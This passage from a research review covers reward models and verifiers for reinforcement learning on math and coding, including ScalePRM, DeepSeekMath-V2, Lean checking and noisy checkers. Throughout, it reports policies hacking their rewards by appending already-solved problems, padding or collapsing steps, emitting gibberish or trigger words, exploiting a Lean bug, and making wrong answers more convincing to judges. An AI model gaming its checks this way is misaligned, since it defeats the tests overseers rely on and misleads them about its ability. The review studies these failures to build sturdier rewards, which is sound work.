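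Summation isn't always the worst choice, however. Without its gate, Agrawal and colleagues' method adds up the PRM's scores from each step onward and compares the sums within each group of attempts. Training on this reward reached 67.7 percent on GSM8K, compared with 31.16 percent for the product of the same PRM's scores. Those runs cut solutions off at 512 tokens, which left little room for padding and may explain why the sum did so little harm.

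Changing the rule can therefore remove an easy exploit and postpone hacking, but in these experiments it didn't make a frozen PRM safe as the only reward. The runs that held up longest all included some answer-key reward, whether for a tenth of the problems, through continual updates to the PRM, or as a gate. The evidence is narrow, because every policy in the five experiments was a Qwen model with at most 7 billion parameters. In the wider literature, Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

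Best-of-N accuracy and ProcessBench would not have predicted any of these failures, since both test a PRM on solutions from policies that were not trained on its scores. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that developers should judge a PRM by what happens to a policy that trains on it. Such a test requires a training run for each PRM, and its result depends on the rule, the baseline and the length limit used in that run as well as on the PRM.

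## Models that grade their own reasoning: ScalePRM and DeepSeekMath-V2

An answer key helped keep PRM training stable, but many problems have none, because they ask for a proof or because nobody knows the answer yet. Developers can then have a language model grade the work, and the most readily available one is the policy itself or another model of the same family. Such a grader can attempt any problem the policy can, but it may also accept the mistakes the policy tends to make.

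### Sixteen checks of every step

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM without access to the true answers, then used it as the reward for a policy. They first released the paper in December 2025 as *SPARK*. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 mathematics problems. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model then checked each solution 16 times without seeing the answer. In each check, it commented on every step, marked the step correct or incorrect, and ended with a verdict on the whole solution.

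The researchers took a majority vote on each step separately. For example, if 15 of the 16 checks accept step 1 of the garden solution, 5 accept step 2 and 12 accept step 3, the labels are correct, incorrect and correct. The researchers then randomly picked one of the checks that agreed with the vote on every step, and used its full text as a training example. They fine-tuned the 14-billion-parameter model as a scorer on about 63,000 such examples. One version of the scorer writes only its verdicts, and another writes a reason before each verdict.

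The researchers tested the synthetic labels by marking 788 steps themselves without looking at the labels. Their marks agreed with a single check on 76 percent of the steps and with the vote of 16 checks on 89 percent. If the checks had erred independently, and equally often on every step, voting would have raised agreement from 76 percent to almost 99. The shortfall suggests that repeated checks by one model tend to fail on the same steps, although mistakes in the researchers' marks may account for some of it.

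On ProcessBench, the scorer trained on voted labels had an F1 of 67.5, compared with 63.9 for one trained on single checks and 66.4 for one trained on checks made with the true answer in view. Rahman and colleagues explain that a checker that sees a right answer tends to pass the flawed steps that led to it, as an answer-guided check might pass step 2 of the garden solution. A one-point lead is weak evidence that seeing the true answer does harm, but voting clearly made up for not having it. Voting also raised F1 from 61.8 to 65.1 when the same 14-billion-parameter model wrote the solutions, checked them and served as the base of the scorer.

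### A reward without true answers

The researchers first fine-tuned the policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, to write solutions in marked steps. They then trained it with GRPO on 17,000 new problems, with 16 attempts at each. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if the scorer's final verdict was "yes" and the attempt followed a few format rules, and 0 otherwise. This reward doesn't add up step scores, so repeating sound steps doesn't raise it.

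Rahman and colleagues evaluated the policy by measuring how often its final answer was right on six benchmarks with known answers. Those answers were not used in the scorer's labels or in the reward, so the training scorer and the evaluation scorer were separate. The table gives accuracy in percent, with one attempt per problem.

| Benchmark | Before RL | Answer key as reward | Scorer, verdicts only | Scorer with reasons |
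|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 79.0 | 83.7 | 82.8 | 85.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 26.7 | 26.7 | 30.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 3.3 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 20.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 52.5 | 59.1 | 62.5 | 66.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 34.7 | 40.0 | 38.7 | 42.7 |
| MinervaMath | 34.2 | 37.5 | 37.1 | 40.1 |
| Average | 34.5 | 43.9 | 44.1 | 47.4 |

The scorer with reasons beat the answer key on every benchmark. On each AIME, it led by only one problem out of 30. But the researchers also sampled 16 solutions per problem, and the average across the six benchmarks was 45.2 percent for the scorer and 41.4 percent for the answer key, so the lead doesn't depend on a few lucky answers.

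Gains on Qwen2.5-Math-7B need a further check because Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which random rewards raised this model's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, for reasons that researchers still dispute. Rahman and colleagues therefore trained one policy with rewards decided by coin flips. Its accuracy didn't change, so in their set-up, at least, the reward had to be informative to raise it.

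It is less clear why the scorer did better than the answer key. One possibility is that it rejected solutions like the garden one, which an answer key rewards in full. But the verdicts-only scorer should have rejected them too, and it barely beat the key. The verdicts-only scorer also had the higher ProcessBench score, 67.5 against 65.7, so a developer choosing between the two scorers by ProcessBench score would have picked the weaker reward.

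The labels came from a model that was newer than the policy and more than four times its size. The experiment therefore compares a stronger model's judgment of the reasoning with a check that only matches the answer. It doesn't show that a policy can do better by grading itself than by using true answers.

### Three exploits and their remedies

Without the format rules, both versions of the scorer gave perfect rewards within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on MATH-500 and the two AIME sets fell to nearly zero. The policy had learned to attempt the given problem and then append a different one it had already solved, and the scorer graded the appended problem. An ORM trained on the same data lasted until about step 400, then collapsed suddenly.

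Three rules stopped this. A solution had to contain exactly one answer field and exactly one boxed expression, and nothing could follow the answer. Breaking any rule earned a reward of 0, whatever the verdict. These rules didn't depend on a model's judgement, so the policy could not get past them with a persuasive solution.

The other two exploits appeared when the researchers tried to use the step verdicts directly. One reward mixed them with the final verdict:

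$$r=0.4\,\frac{k}{n}+0.6\,y,$$

where $k$ of the $n$ steps pass and $y$ is 1 if the whole solution passes. A failed solution in which 8 of 10 steps pass earns 0.32. If the policy splits the eight good steps into 38, then 38 of 40 pass and the solution earns 0.38. When every attempt in a GRPO group fails, that small difference is all there is to learn from. The policy solved one problem in 19 steps early in training and in 39 steps later on, with simple additions spread over several steps. Rewarding only the final verdict removes the incentive, because the number of steps no longer enters the reward.

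A more selective rule also led to longer and longer solutions. It reinforced only the accepted steps of good solutions and discouraged only the rejected steps of bad ones. As solutions grew, the scorer missed most of their errors, so the rule did little to separate good steps from bad ones. Rahman and colleagues used step penalties to counter this. The selective rule gave their best average on MATH-500 and the two AIME sets, 44.0 percent, compared with 41.1 percent for the final verdict alone.

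The last exploit came from dividing the reward by the number of steps, which looks like a natural cure for padding but here caused the opposite problem. Under a rule borrowed from earlier work, each accepted step in an $n$-step solution earned $1/n$, so a step in a ten-step solution earned 0.1 and the only step of a one-step solution earned 1. The policy began to put its whole solution into a single step. The scorer still tried to divide the text into parts, but it usually accepted the first part, which was enough to earn the reward. The remedy was again a step penalty.

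### Training a grader of proofs

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025) also worked without an answer key, because they wanted a model that writes proofs in ordinary language. Unlike Rahman and colleagues, they began with human judgements.

DeepSeekMath-V2 uses a collection of 17,503 competition problems, for which an earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs. Mathematical experts scored a sample of these proofs, giving 1 to complete and rigorous proofs, 0.5 to those with sound logic but small errors or gaps, and 0 to those with fatal flaws.

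The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a verifier, a language model that reads a problem and a proof, describes any faults it finds, and gives a score $s'$. (The verifier here has three possible verdicts instead of two.) If the experts' score was $s$, the verifier's reward was

$$1-|s'-s|,$$

provided that its output followed the required format.

Under this reward, a verifier can earn full marks even when its criticism is wrong. Suppose a proof fails because it divides by a quantity that may be zero, and the experts gave it 0. A verifier that also gives 0, but objects to a valid step elsewhere, earns full reward. A policy that used this criticism to revise its proof would try to fix the valid step instead of the error.

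To close the gap, the experts also graded a sample of the verifier's criticisms, and the researchers trained a *meta-verifier* on those grades. The meta-verifier reads the problem, the proof and the criticism, and judges whether the faults are real and whether they justify the score. The verifier's reward became the product of the format check, the accuracy of its score and the meta-verifier's grade. The verifier could now lose its reward for inventing a fault, even when its score was right.

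On held-out proofs, the average grade of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier that gave these grades also supplied the training reward, so the rise could mean that the criticisms became more truthful or only that the verifier learned to write criticisms that the meta-verifier grades highly.

### Rewarding a truthful self-assessment

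With the verifier's score as the reward, the researchers trained a policy to write proofs. They found that the policy, when asked to write a proof and assess it in one go, tended to call the proof correct even where the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore had it follow every proof with a self-assessment in the verifier's format, and rewarded both parts:

$$R=0.76\,s+0.24\,\bigl(1-|s'-s|\bigr)\,m.$$

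Here $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score the policy gives itself, and $m$ is the meta-verifier's grade for the self-assessment. The whole reward is 0 if the format is wrong. With $m=1$, the formula gives these rewards:

| Verifier's score | Policy's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
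| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The researchers wanted a policy that can't solve a problem to get a higher reward for admitting it than for bluffing, and a higher one still for finding and fixing the error before it finishes.

However, the formula compares the policy's assessment with the verifier's rather than with the truth. Suppose a proof has a fatal flaw that the verifier misses, so $s=1$. The policy receives a reward of 1.00 if it calls the proof correct and 0.76 if it reports the flaw. The reward always encourages agreement with the verifier, so it encourages truthfulness only when the verifier is right.

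In each round of training, the policy also starts from the verifier's parameters. From the second round on, the verifier starts from a model that combines proof writing and proof checking. This is efficient because recognizing a gap in a proof and avoiding one require much of the same knowledge, but a blind spot in one role can easily carry over to the other.

A stronger policy writes proofs with subtler faults, so the verifier needs new labels, and experts become slow to produce them. The researchers therefore automated the labeling. For each new proof, they sampled many analyses and ran several meta-verifications on each analysis that reported a fault. An analysis counted as valid if most of its meta-verifications confirmed the fault. If enough valid analyses gave the proof the lowest score found across all its analyses, that score became the label. If no reported fault was confirmed, the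 label was 1. They discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts.

In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labeling entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks. But a label of 1 means only that repeated searches by the same kind of model found no flaws.

### Selecting proofs and grading the results

For the hardest problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. In each round, it selected the 64 proofs with the highest average scores, paired each with eight analyses from its checks, preferably critical ones, and wrote a revised proof for every pair, for a total of 512 revisions. The process stopped after 16 rounds or as soon as a proof passed all 64 checks. The model used the same parameters for writing and checking.

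Passing 64 checks is strong evidence for a proof only if each check has a fair chance of catching a flaw. If the checks are independent and each has a 5 percent chance of catching the flaw, all 64 miss it about 4 percent of the time. If the chance is 1 percent, they all miss it about 53 percent of the time. If the model can't detect the flaw at all, more checks don't help, and a search through hundreds of revisions will tend to find proofs with such flaws.

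Whether it did so in practice depends on who graded the results, and that varied from test to test:

| Test | Grader | Result |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | Human experts | 5 of 6 problems solved |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | Human experts | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on a fifth |
| Putnam 2024 (US undergraduates) | Human experts | 118 of 120 points |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | DeepSeek's own experts | Ahead of Google DeepMind's Deep Think on the basic half, close to it on the advanced half |
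| 91 in-house problems | The final verifier | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every category |
| IMO Shortlist 2024, 31 problems | The final verifier | Scores rise with each round of revision |

The human grades matter most. For the three competitions, the experts graded the highest-scoring proof for each problem. The problems they judged fully solved were ones where a proof had passed all 64 checks. On the problems it did not fully solve, the model had usually identified the real fault itself. The verifier's judgement therefore remained reliable on 24 hard problems after heavy optimization against it, unlike that of any frozen PRM in the earlier experiments. The paper describes the graders only as "mathematical experts", so it is unclear whether they were independent of DeepSeek.

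The comparison on the in-house problems is much weaker. DeepSeek's model had been trained to score well with this line of verifiers and the two rival models had not, so any error that the verifier rewards would raise only DeepSeek's score. The Shortlist experiment has a similar weakness. Shao and colleagues had the policy choose the best of 32 proofs by its own scores, and found that the verifier rated the chosen proofs well above average. Training had rewarded the policy for predicting the verifier's scores, so a result like this was almost certain whether or not the chosen proofs were better.

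### When the writer and the grader share an error

DeepSeek trained DeepSeekMath-V2 to grade, but Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is PRM Necessary?*, tested how well reasoning models grade without such training. They used DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning without step labels. When prompted to check steps, the two models scored 83.5 and 83.7 F1 on ProcessBench, above the 78.3 of the best conventional PRM in the comparison. When the researchers trained a smaller model on mathematics problems, its ProcessBench score rose along with its accuracy, and often rose first. Models evidently learn something about checking solutions when they learn to solve problems.

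But models are also worse at judging solutions to problems they can't solve, which is where the policy most needs a reliable grader. Feng and colleagues sorted the ProcessBench problems by whether the model could solve them. From their counts, QwQ-32B judged 83 percent of solutions correctly when it could solve the problem and 72 percent when it couldn't. The figures were 82 and 69 percent for DeepSeek-R1, and 73 and 31 percent for Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary instruction-following model. Hard problems may be harder for any grader to judge, so shared errors may not explain the whole gap.

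In their Self-PRM method, a model ranks its own solutions. With 64 solutions per problem, it mostly matched or slightly beat majority voting:

| Model | Selection method | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | CNMO 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Majority vote | 86.7 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| QwQ-32B | Self-PRM | 90.0 | 80.0 | 83.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Majority vote | 86.7 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Self-PRM | 86.7 | 83.3 | 83.3 |

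CNMO is a Chinese competition. The gains amount to one or two problems on a test of 30, and half of the comparisons show no gain, though the paper calls the improvement consistent. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM did no better than majority voting with either model.

The averages don't show how poorly the models graded their own solutions to the hardest problems. On one CNMO problem, QwQ-32B accepted 55 of its 64 solutions, and only 2 of the 55 were right. DeepSeek-R1 accepted 39 of its solutions to the same problem, and 10 were right. Feng and colleagues list 12 hard problems for QwQ-32B. Their counts add up to 768 solutions, of which 2.3 percent were right. The model accepted 174 of the 768, and 6 of those, or 3.4 percent, were right. Keeping only the solutions that the model accepted was therefore only slightly better than picking at random.

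In training, such errors reinforce themselves. The clearest example is a reward based on the policy's own majority vote. Suppose a problem's answer is 40 and the policy's eight attempts give 12, 12, 12, 7, 9, 15, 20 and 31. The majority answer is wrong, so the three attempts that gave 12 earn an undeserved reward, but the other five correctly earn 0. For this reason, in a study that Gupta and Joshi report, 92 percent of the rewards were right at the start of training even though only 37 percent of the majority answers were.

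Training then makes 12 more common. Once all eight attempts give 12, every reward is wrong but the policy looks perfect. In another run that Gupta and Joshi describe, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80 to 48 percent within about 260 steps while the reward kept rising. Rahman and colleagues also tried a majority-vote reward. At first it worked as well as a reward based on the answer key, but it collapsed after 150 steps, when the policy had settled on identical wrong answers. Their trained scorer, which had also learned from votes, lasted longer, possibly because it voted on steps written by a different model and stayed fixed while the policy changed.

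### Lean as both trainer and examiner

Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, comes close to being a scorer that developers can safely use for both training and evaluation. A Lean problem is a statement in a formal language, and a solution is a proof in the same language. A small core program, the kernel, checks that every inference follows from fixed rules. Length, confident wording and stock phrases don't affect the result, so a policy can't raise its score through style. The kernel remains just as accurate under optimization that would make a PRM unreliable.

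Developers use Lean's acceptance of a proof both to train provers and to evaluate them. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, an August 2026 review by Yang, Fu and colleagues, describes several provers that train with Lean's acceptance as the reward, including DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina Prover. Their developers also report results on benchmarks where a problem counts as solved if Lean accepts the proof.

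The guarantee covers the formal statement, though, and somebody has to translate the intended problem into it. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) audited five widely used benchmarks and their variants, about 10,000 problems. Their automatic checks raised 4,833 findings, but this isn't an error rate, because the total includes warnings and counts some problems several times. The checks certified a fault in 398 cases, for example with a counterexample.

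Some faults make a problem too easy. One formalization kept an inequality but dropped the request to determine when equality holds. Another encoded a condition on the length of a repeating pattern so that nothing could satisfy it. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so a prover could "solve" that problem without doing the intended mathematics.

Other faults make a problem impossible to prove. One benchmark asks for the integer solutions of $x^2+y^2-1=4xy$. With $u=y-2x$, the equation becomes $u^2-3x^2=1$, and its solutions come from $u+x\sqrt3=(2+\sqrt3)^n$. The benchmark swaps $x$ and $u$, and its formal version also omits the definition of $u$, so no prover can prove it. Lean also evaluates both $2-3$ and $2/0$ as 0 for natural numbers, so a statement that looks right on paper may mean something else in Lean. On corrected subsets, Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that such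 defects had raised some reported scores and lowered others.

A fixed formal statement that is unprovable or trivial does limited harm in training, because attempts at it soon all earn the same reward, which gives GRPO no training signal. The risk grows when a model also writes the formal statement, because it can then earn a reward for a bad translation.

The software around the kernel can also fail. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, a bug let a search command report success although the kernel had not properly verified the proof. At least three published solutions from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. A developer who trains and evaluates with the same faulty version will reward the exploit and then count it as progress. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using patched versions, checking which axioms each proof uses, and training with the strictest available settings. The Lean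 community has since released a separate program that rechecks finished proofs under stricter rules, but it doesn't catch every fault of this type.

Lean can also stabilize a policy that grades itself. Gupta and Joshi reward the policy for the majority-vote answer only if Lean accepts a proof of it. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 percent accuracy on nine benchmarks, nearly the same as the 35.56 percent it reached when trained on true answers. The method first has to translate each answer into a formal statement, and about 15 percent of the answers it certifies are wrong. Certification was still accurate enough for training, presumably because a mistranslation and a wrong majority answer seldom occur together.

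### Evidence from outside the loop

Yang and colleagues conclude from cases like these that a model that learns from its own judgements needs some evidence that comes from neither the policy nor the judge. They cite SPELL, a system whose verifier learned from its own majority votes. Without other evidence, such a verifier can drift until it marks every output correct. SPELL limits the drift by also testing the verifier on questions that fixed rules can settle. In the review's other example, a policy was trained against a judge that had no reference answer. The policy learned to make wrong answers more convincing, and the answers also misled judges from other model families, so switching to a judge from another family is not always enough.

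The rule applies to evaluation too. Yang and colleagues consider it circular to train on rewards from a language-model judge and then run the final evaluation with a judge from the same family. They recommend using an unrelated judge, a set of human grades kept out of training, or a related task with checkable answers. They also warn that an independent check can still be invalid. For example, Lean's verdict doesn't depend on the policy, but Lean can still certify a proof of the wrong theorem.

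Developers turn to self-grading where outside evidence is scarce, but evaluation takes far fewer judgements than training. DeepSeek trained its policy on thousands of problems using its own verifier because experts could not mark every proof. Experts then marked the best proofs for 24 problems, and those marks are better evidence of the policy's ability than the verifier's marks on all 91 in-house problems.

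## Models that check final answers: accurate on a test set, exploited in training

Grading a final answer against an answer key requires deciding whether the two match, even when they are written differently. On a geometry problem, the key may list π/4 while the policy's answer is 45°. Developers usually check for a match with a program of hand-written rules, and they often use the same program for both the training reward and the benchmark score. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model would judge matches better, first on a fixed set of solutions and then as the reward in training.

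### What the rules reject

The researchers took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics training sets and had several models attempt them. GPT-4o then labeled each solution by comparing its answer with the key. These labels agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 1,000 solutions.

A checker's *precision* is the share of accepted solutions that are correct, and its *recall* is the share of correct solutions that it accepts. On solutions from a strong 32-billion-parameter model, three popular rule-based checkers had a precision of about 99 percent or higher. The simplest, which mostly compares character strings, had an average recall of 86 percent. The other two can parse mathematical notation and averaged 92 and 93 percent, but they still rejected 45° as a match for π/4.

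Recall was lower for stronger models, which solve harder problems with answers that are more difficult to match. It ranged from 78 to 88 percent on the hardest of the four sets and from 35 to 58 percent on general science questions. A rule-based checker can therefore become less accurate as the policy improves, even if the policy never exploits it.

### A second checker in training

To recover the rejected answers, Huang and colleagues built a hybrid checker. It applies the rules to each solution first, then uses a language model to recheck only those that the rules reject. They used this hybrid as the reward when training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. In one run, the language model was a general reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. In another, it was the same model after they had fine-tuned it on about 20,000 examples of checks that agreed with GPT-4o.

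| Second checker | Precision on rejected solutions (%) | Recall on rejected solutions (%) | Benchmark accuracy after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 55.0 |
| General model | 68 | 49 | 57.3 |
| Same model, fine-tuned | 73 | 62 | 55.6 |

The last column shows the average score over six benchmarks for the best version saved during each run. The policy scored 41.0 percent before training. Adding the general model raised the score by 2.3 points and increased training time by about a quarter. With the fine-tuned model, most of that gain disappeared, even though it was the better checker on the test set.

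The researchers found the cause by also having GPT-4o score the policy's solutions to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint. After about 450 iterations, the reward from the fine-tuned checker surged, and GPT-4o's scores later fell steeply. The policy had begun to answer with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of gibberish. The rules rejected these answers, but the hybrid then passed them to the fine-tuned model, which accepted them. Such a hybrid keeps the precision of its rules only if the second checker is also hard to fool.

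GPT-4o, the evaluation scorer, had also labeled the test set and filtered the fine-tuning examples, so it was not entirely independent. The evaluation might have missed errors that GPT-4o shared with the fine-tuned checker. GPT-4o did not share the checker's error of accepting gibberish, so their scores diverged. The benchmark accuracies came from a third scorer, a script adapted from the Qwen team's evaluation code. If that script favoured any policy, it was probably the one trained on rules alone, which had learned to write answers that rules accept. The 2.3-point gain is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of the script, though it comes from single runs.

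Fine-tuning a checker doesn't always make it exploitable. On a second mathematics dataset, training with rules alone reached 58.7 percent. Adding the fine-tuned checker lowered this to 55.5 percent, while adding general-verifier, another group's fine-tuned checker, raised it to 60.6 percent. General-verifier was also the most accurate checker on the test set, where it found 86 percent of the wrongly rejected solutions, compared with 49 percent for the general model. But on the first dataset it did no better as a reward (57.0 percent) than the general model.

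### The checker that the policy did not exploit

Huang and colleagues then looked for a test that could have predicted the exploitation. They wrote 13 kinds of fake answer, including lone symbols, gibberish and assurances that the answer is correct, and paired them with 471 problems. The general model accepted lone symbols 23.6 percent of the time and gibberish 20.8 percent of the time. For the fine-tuned model, the rates were 29.5 percent and 10.6 percent. Both models were easy to fool, but a developer could not have used these results to predict which one the policy would exploit. The researchers suspect that their policy was too weak to find the general model's flaws and that a stronger one might find them.

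Both of these checkers are generative, like ThinkPRM. A *discriminative* checker outputs the verdict without writing an analysis first. The 3-billion-parameter version of xVerify, a discriminative checker, accepted at most 1.1 percent of the fake answers in any of the six main categories. When the researchers used it as the second checker in training, its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. The policy's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose to 21.7 percent by the end, compared with 20.4 percent with the general model.

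They give two reasons for the difference. First, a fake answer can influence a checker's written analysis. If the answer begins by confidently claiming to be right, the analysis may continue the same way and end in acceptance. A checker that gives its verdict directly has no analysis to influence. Second, they suggest that training on a two-way decision teaches a checker to ignore features unrelated to correctness, whereas training to generate text may teach it to rely on style.

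Both reasons are plausible, but the experiment does not isolate them. xVerify also differs from the exploited checker in size and training data, and in the *ScalePRM* experiments, the scorer that wrote reasons gave a better reward than the one that wrote only verdicts. One run without exploitation is also limited evidence. Gupta and Joshi report that in one experiment, training against a language-model judge collapsed on 5 of 10 random seeds, mostly onto empty answers.

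### Random errors and exploitable errors

Error rates predict the course of training well only if the errors are random. An error is random in this sense if its probability depends on whether the solution is correct and on nothing else about it. If the checker accepts correct solutions with probability $t$ and wrong ones with probability $f$, these are also their average rewards. The difference is

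$$J=t-f=1-(1-t)-f,$$

or one minus both error rates. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that under GRPO the average advantage of correct solutions exceeds that of wrong ones by $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. In their simplified model, the policy improves if $J$ is positive, drifts if it is zero, and gets worse if it is negative. A checker that rejects 30 percent of correct solutions and accepts 10 percent of wrong ones has $J=0.6$, so the policy learns more slowly but eventually reaches the same accuracy.

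Real training runs stop before reaching the long-run result. Gupta and Joshi summarize an experiment by Rad and colleagues in which a policy trained on programming tasks reached 20.8 percent with clean rewards. With $J=0.3$, it reached 16.0 percent when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 percent when most were false positives.

The same factor shows why the collapse in the hybrid experiment was hard to foresee. If half the solutions in the test set were correct, the measured precision and recall imply a $J$ of about 0.93 for the rules alone and about 0.95 with either the general or the fine-tuned model added. All three values are far above zero, and those for the two hybrids are almost equal.

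Errors are *systematic* when they depend on a feature of the solution, such as its format or a particular word. A policy can learn to produce or avoid that feature. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) measured the consequences on sums of three to six decimal numbers, which can be checked exactly. They built known errors into the training checker and used an exact checker for evaluation. The table gives accuracy in percent after 500 training steps.

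| Error built into the training checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects solutions that use a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10 percent of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any solution containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
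| Accepts any solution containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Before training, the models scored 20.6 and 16.2 percent. Random errors at a 50 percent rate mostly slowed learning, although OLMo still scored up to 13.5 points lower within the fixed budget than it would have without them. The systematic false negative did almost no harm because the policies stopped using the marker. In a more extreme test, the checker rejected every solution in English, and the Qwen policy learned to answer in Chinese.

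The two trigger words had such different effects because the policy used them differently. It opened each solution with "Certainly" and then did the arithmetic as before. Once nearly every solution contained the word, nearly all the rewards were equal, and learning stopped at a mediocre level. With "python", the policy wrote a short program and then made up its output, since it couldn't run code. Training reinforced these wrong solutions over the step-by-step arithmetic that had been earning rewards legitimately.

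Egashira and colleagues measure this with the *conditional advantage* of a trigger. They compute each solution's advantage from the exact checker's verdicts and average it over the solutions that contain the trigger. A negative value means these solutions tend to be worse than the rest. The outcome also depends on how common the trigger is before training. The phrases "reason step by" and "let me verify" had nearly the same conditional advantage, −0.13 and −0.14. The first initially appeared in 12.8 percent of solutions, and rewarding it reduced accuracy to about 2 percent, as the policy began repeating its instructions. The second initially appeared in 5.9 percent, and the policy reached about 89 percent accuracy without adopting it.

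To be exploited, a trigger must also earn more reward than ordinary solutions do. When the checker accepted wrong "python" solutions only half the time, the policy did not exploit the error, probably because ordinary solutions soon earned reward more than half the time.

A checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how training would go. One checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one, on either side. Restricting it to one side halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but training went worse, apparently because the policy learned to overestimate or underestimate. The checker with the "python" flaw ruined training for another policy but did not harm an instruction-tuned Qwen model, which never wrote the word.

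Mixing in the exact checker once every ten steps largely removed the plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse required it every second step. Even then, the policy generally kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

### When an imperfect verifier is good enough

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) draw a more reassuring conclusion from experiments with noisy rewards in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short Python programs, using unit tests as the checker. With a fixed probability $p$, they inverted every test result for a group of attempts. They evaluated the model on 90 other problems without inverting any test results.

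The average reward in late training stayed within one point of the clean run's 89.0 percent for $p$ up to 0.2. It was about two points lower at $p=0.3$ and dropped substantially from $p=0.4$. The confidence intervals are also consistent with larger losses, up to nearly three points at $p=0.2$.

The way they added noise explains much of this tolerance. Inverting all the rewards in a group turns each $r_i$ into $1-r_i$, which reverses the sign of every advantage and leaves its size unchanged. The expected advantage is therefore

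$$(1-p)A_i+p(-A_i)=(1-2p)A_i.$$

At $p=0.2$, the policy still receives 60 percent of the correct signal on average, and each group's ranking is either entirely right or entirely reversed. Inverting results for individual attempts scrambles the ranking instead. At a rate of 10 percent, inverting individual attempts lowered the best reward from 0.900 to 0.864, while inverting whole groups lowered it to 0.891.

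Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best reward on the real tests was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, that reward peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's scores kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90 percent of the correct results, but the smaller one accepted more wrong ones. Each result comes from one run, and the researchers do not identify a particular exploit.

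A checker is therefore "good enough" only under fairly specific conditions. Its errors must be independent of what the policy writes, it must be right clearly more often than wrong, and training must be long enough to make up for the delay. The researchers say they have not shown robustness to persistent biases. Policies also differ in how much error they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0 percent on MATH-500 with rewards inverted on 40 percent of questions, compared with 75.9 percent without errors. In the same experiment, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with rewards inverted on 30 percent.

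Their survey sorts the studies by kind of error, which resolves most of the apparent disagreement. The work that calls noisy data "destructive" replaced answers in the key with wrong answers that the model itself tended to give, rather than inverting rewards at random. The loss grew gradually, from 1.5 points when a tenth of the answers were wrong to 9.8 points when all were. Another study trained on programming tasks with incomplete unit tests. The incomplete tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on held-out tests by only 0.2, because the policy did not learn to produce more of the faulty programs that passed.

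The survey also finds that checkers of the same type can err in opposite directions. Rules that compare answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones, and language-model judges, including those that grade by rubric, mostly err by accepting wrong ones. But rules that test only a by-product of the task can be easy to cheat, and one reward model rejected 39 percent of correct responses while accepting only 2 percent of wrong ones. Developers therefore have to measure which way each checker errs.

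### Accurate scores that teach slowly

A checker can also be a poor scorer for training even if it makes no mistakes. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a reward model's accuracy as the share of response pairs it ranks correctly. Accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. The paper measures this with *reward variance*, the variance of the scores over responses that the policy is likely to write.

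Suppose four solutions improve from the first to the last. One scorer gives them 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, and another gives 0.2, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8. The first ranks all six pairs correctly and the second only four. But the variance of the second scorer's scores is 0.125, a thousand times that of the first. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

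$$(\text{average reward variance})^{-1/3}.$$

Other things being equal, this minimum is ten times as long for the more accurate scorer. When solutions receive similar scores, training only weakly favors one over another, so each update to the policy is small.

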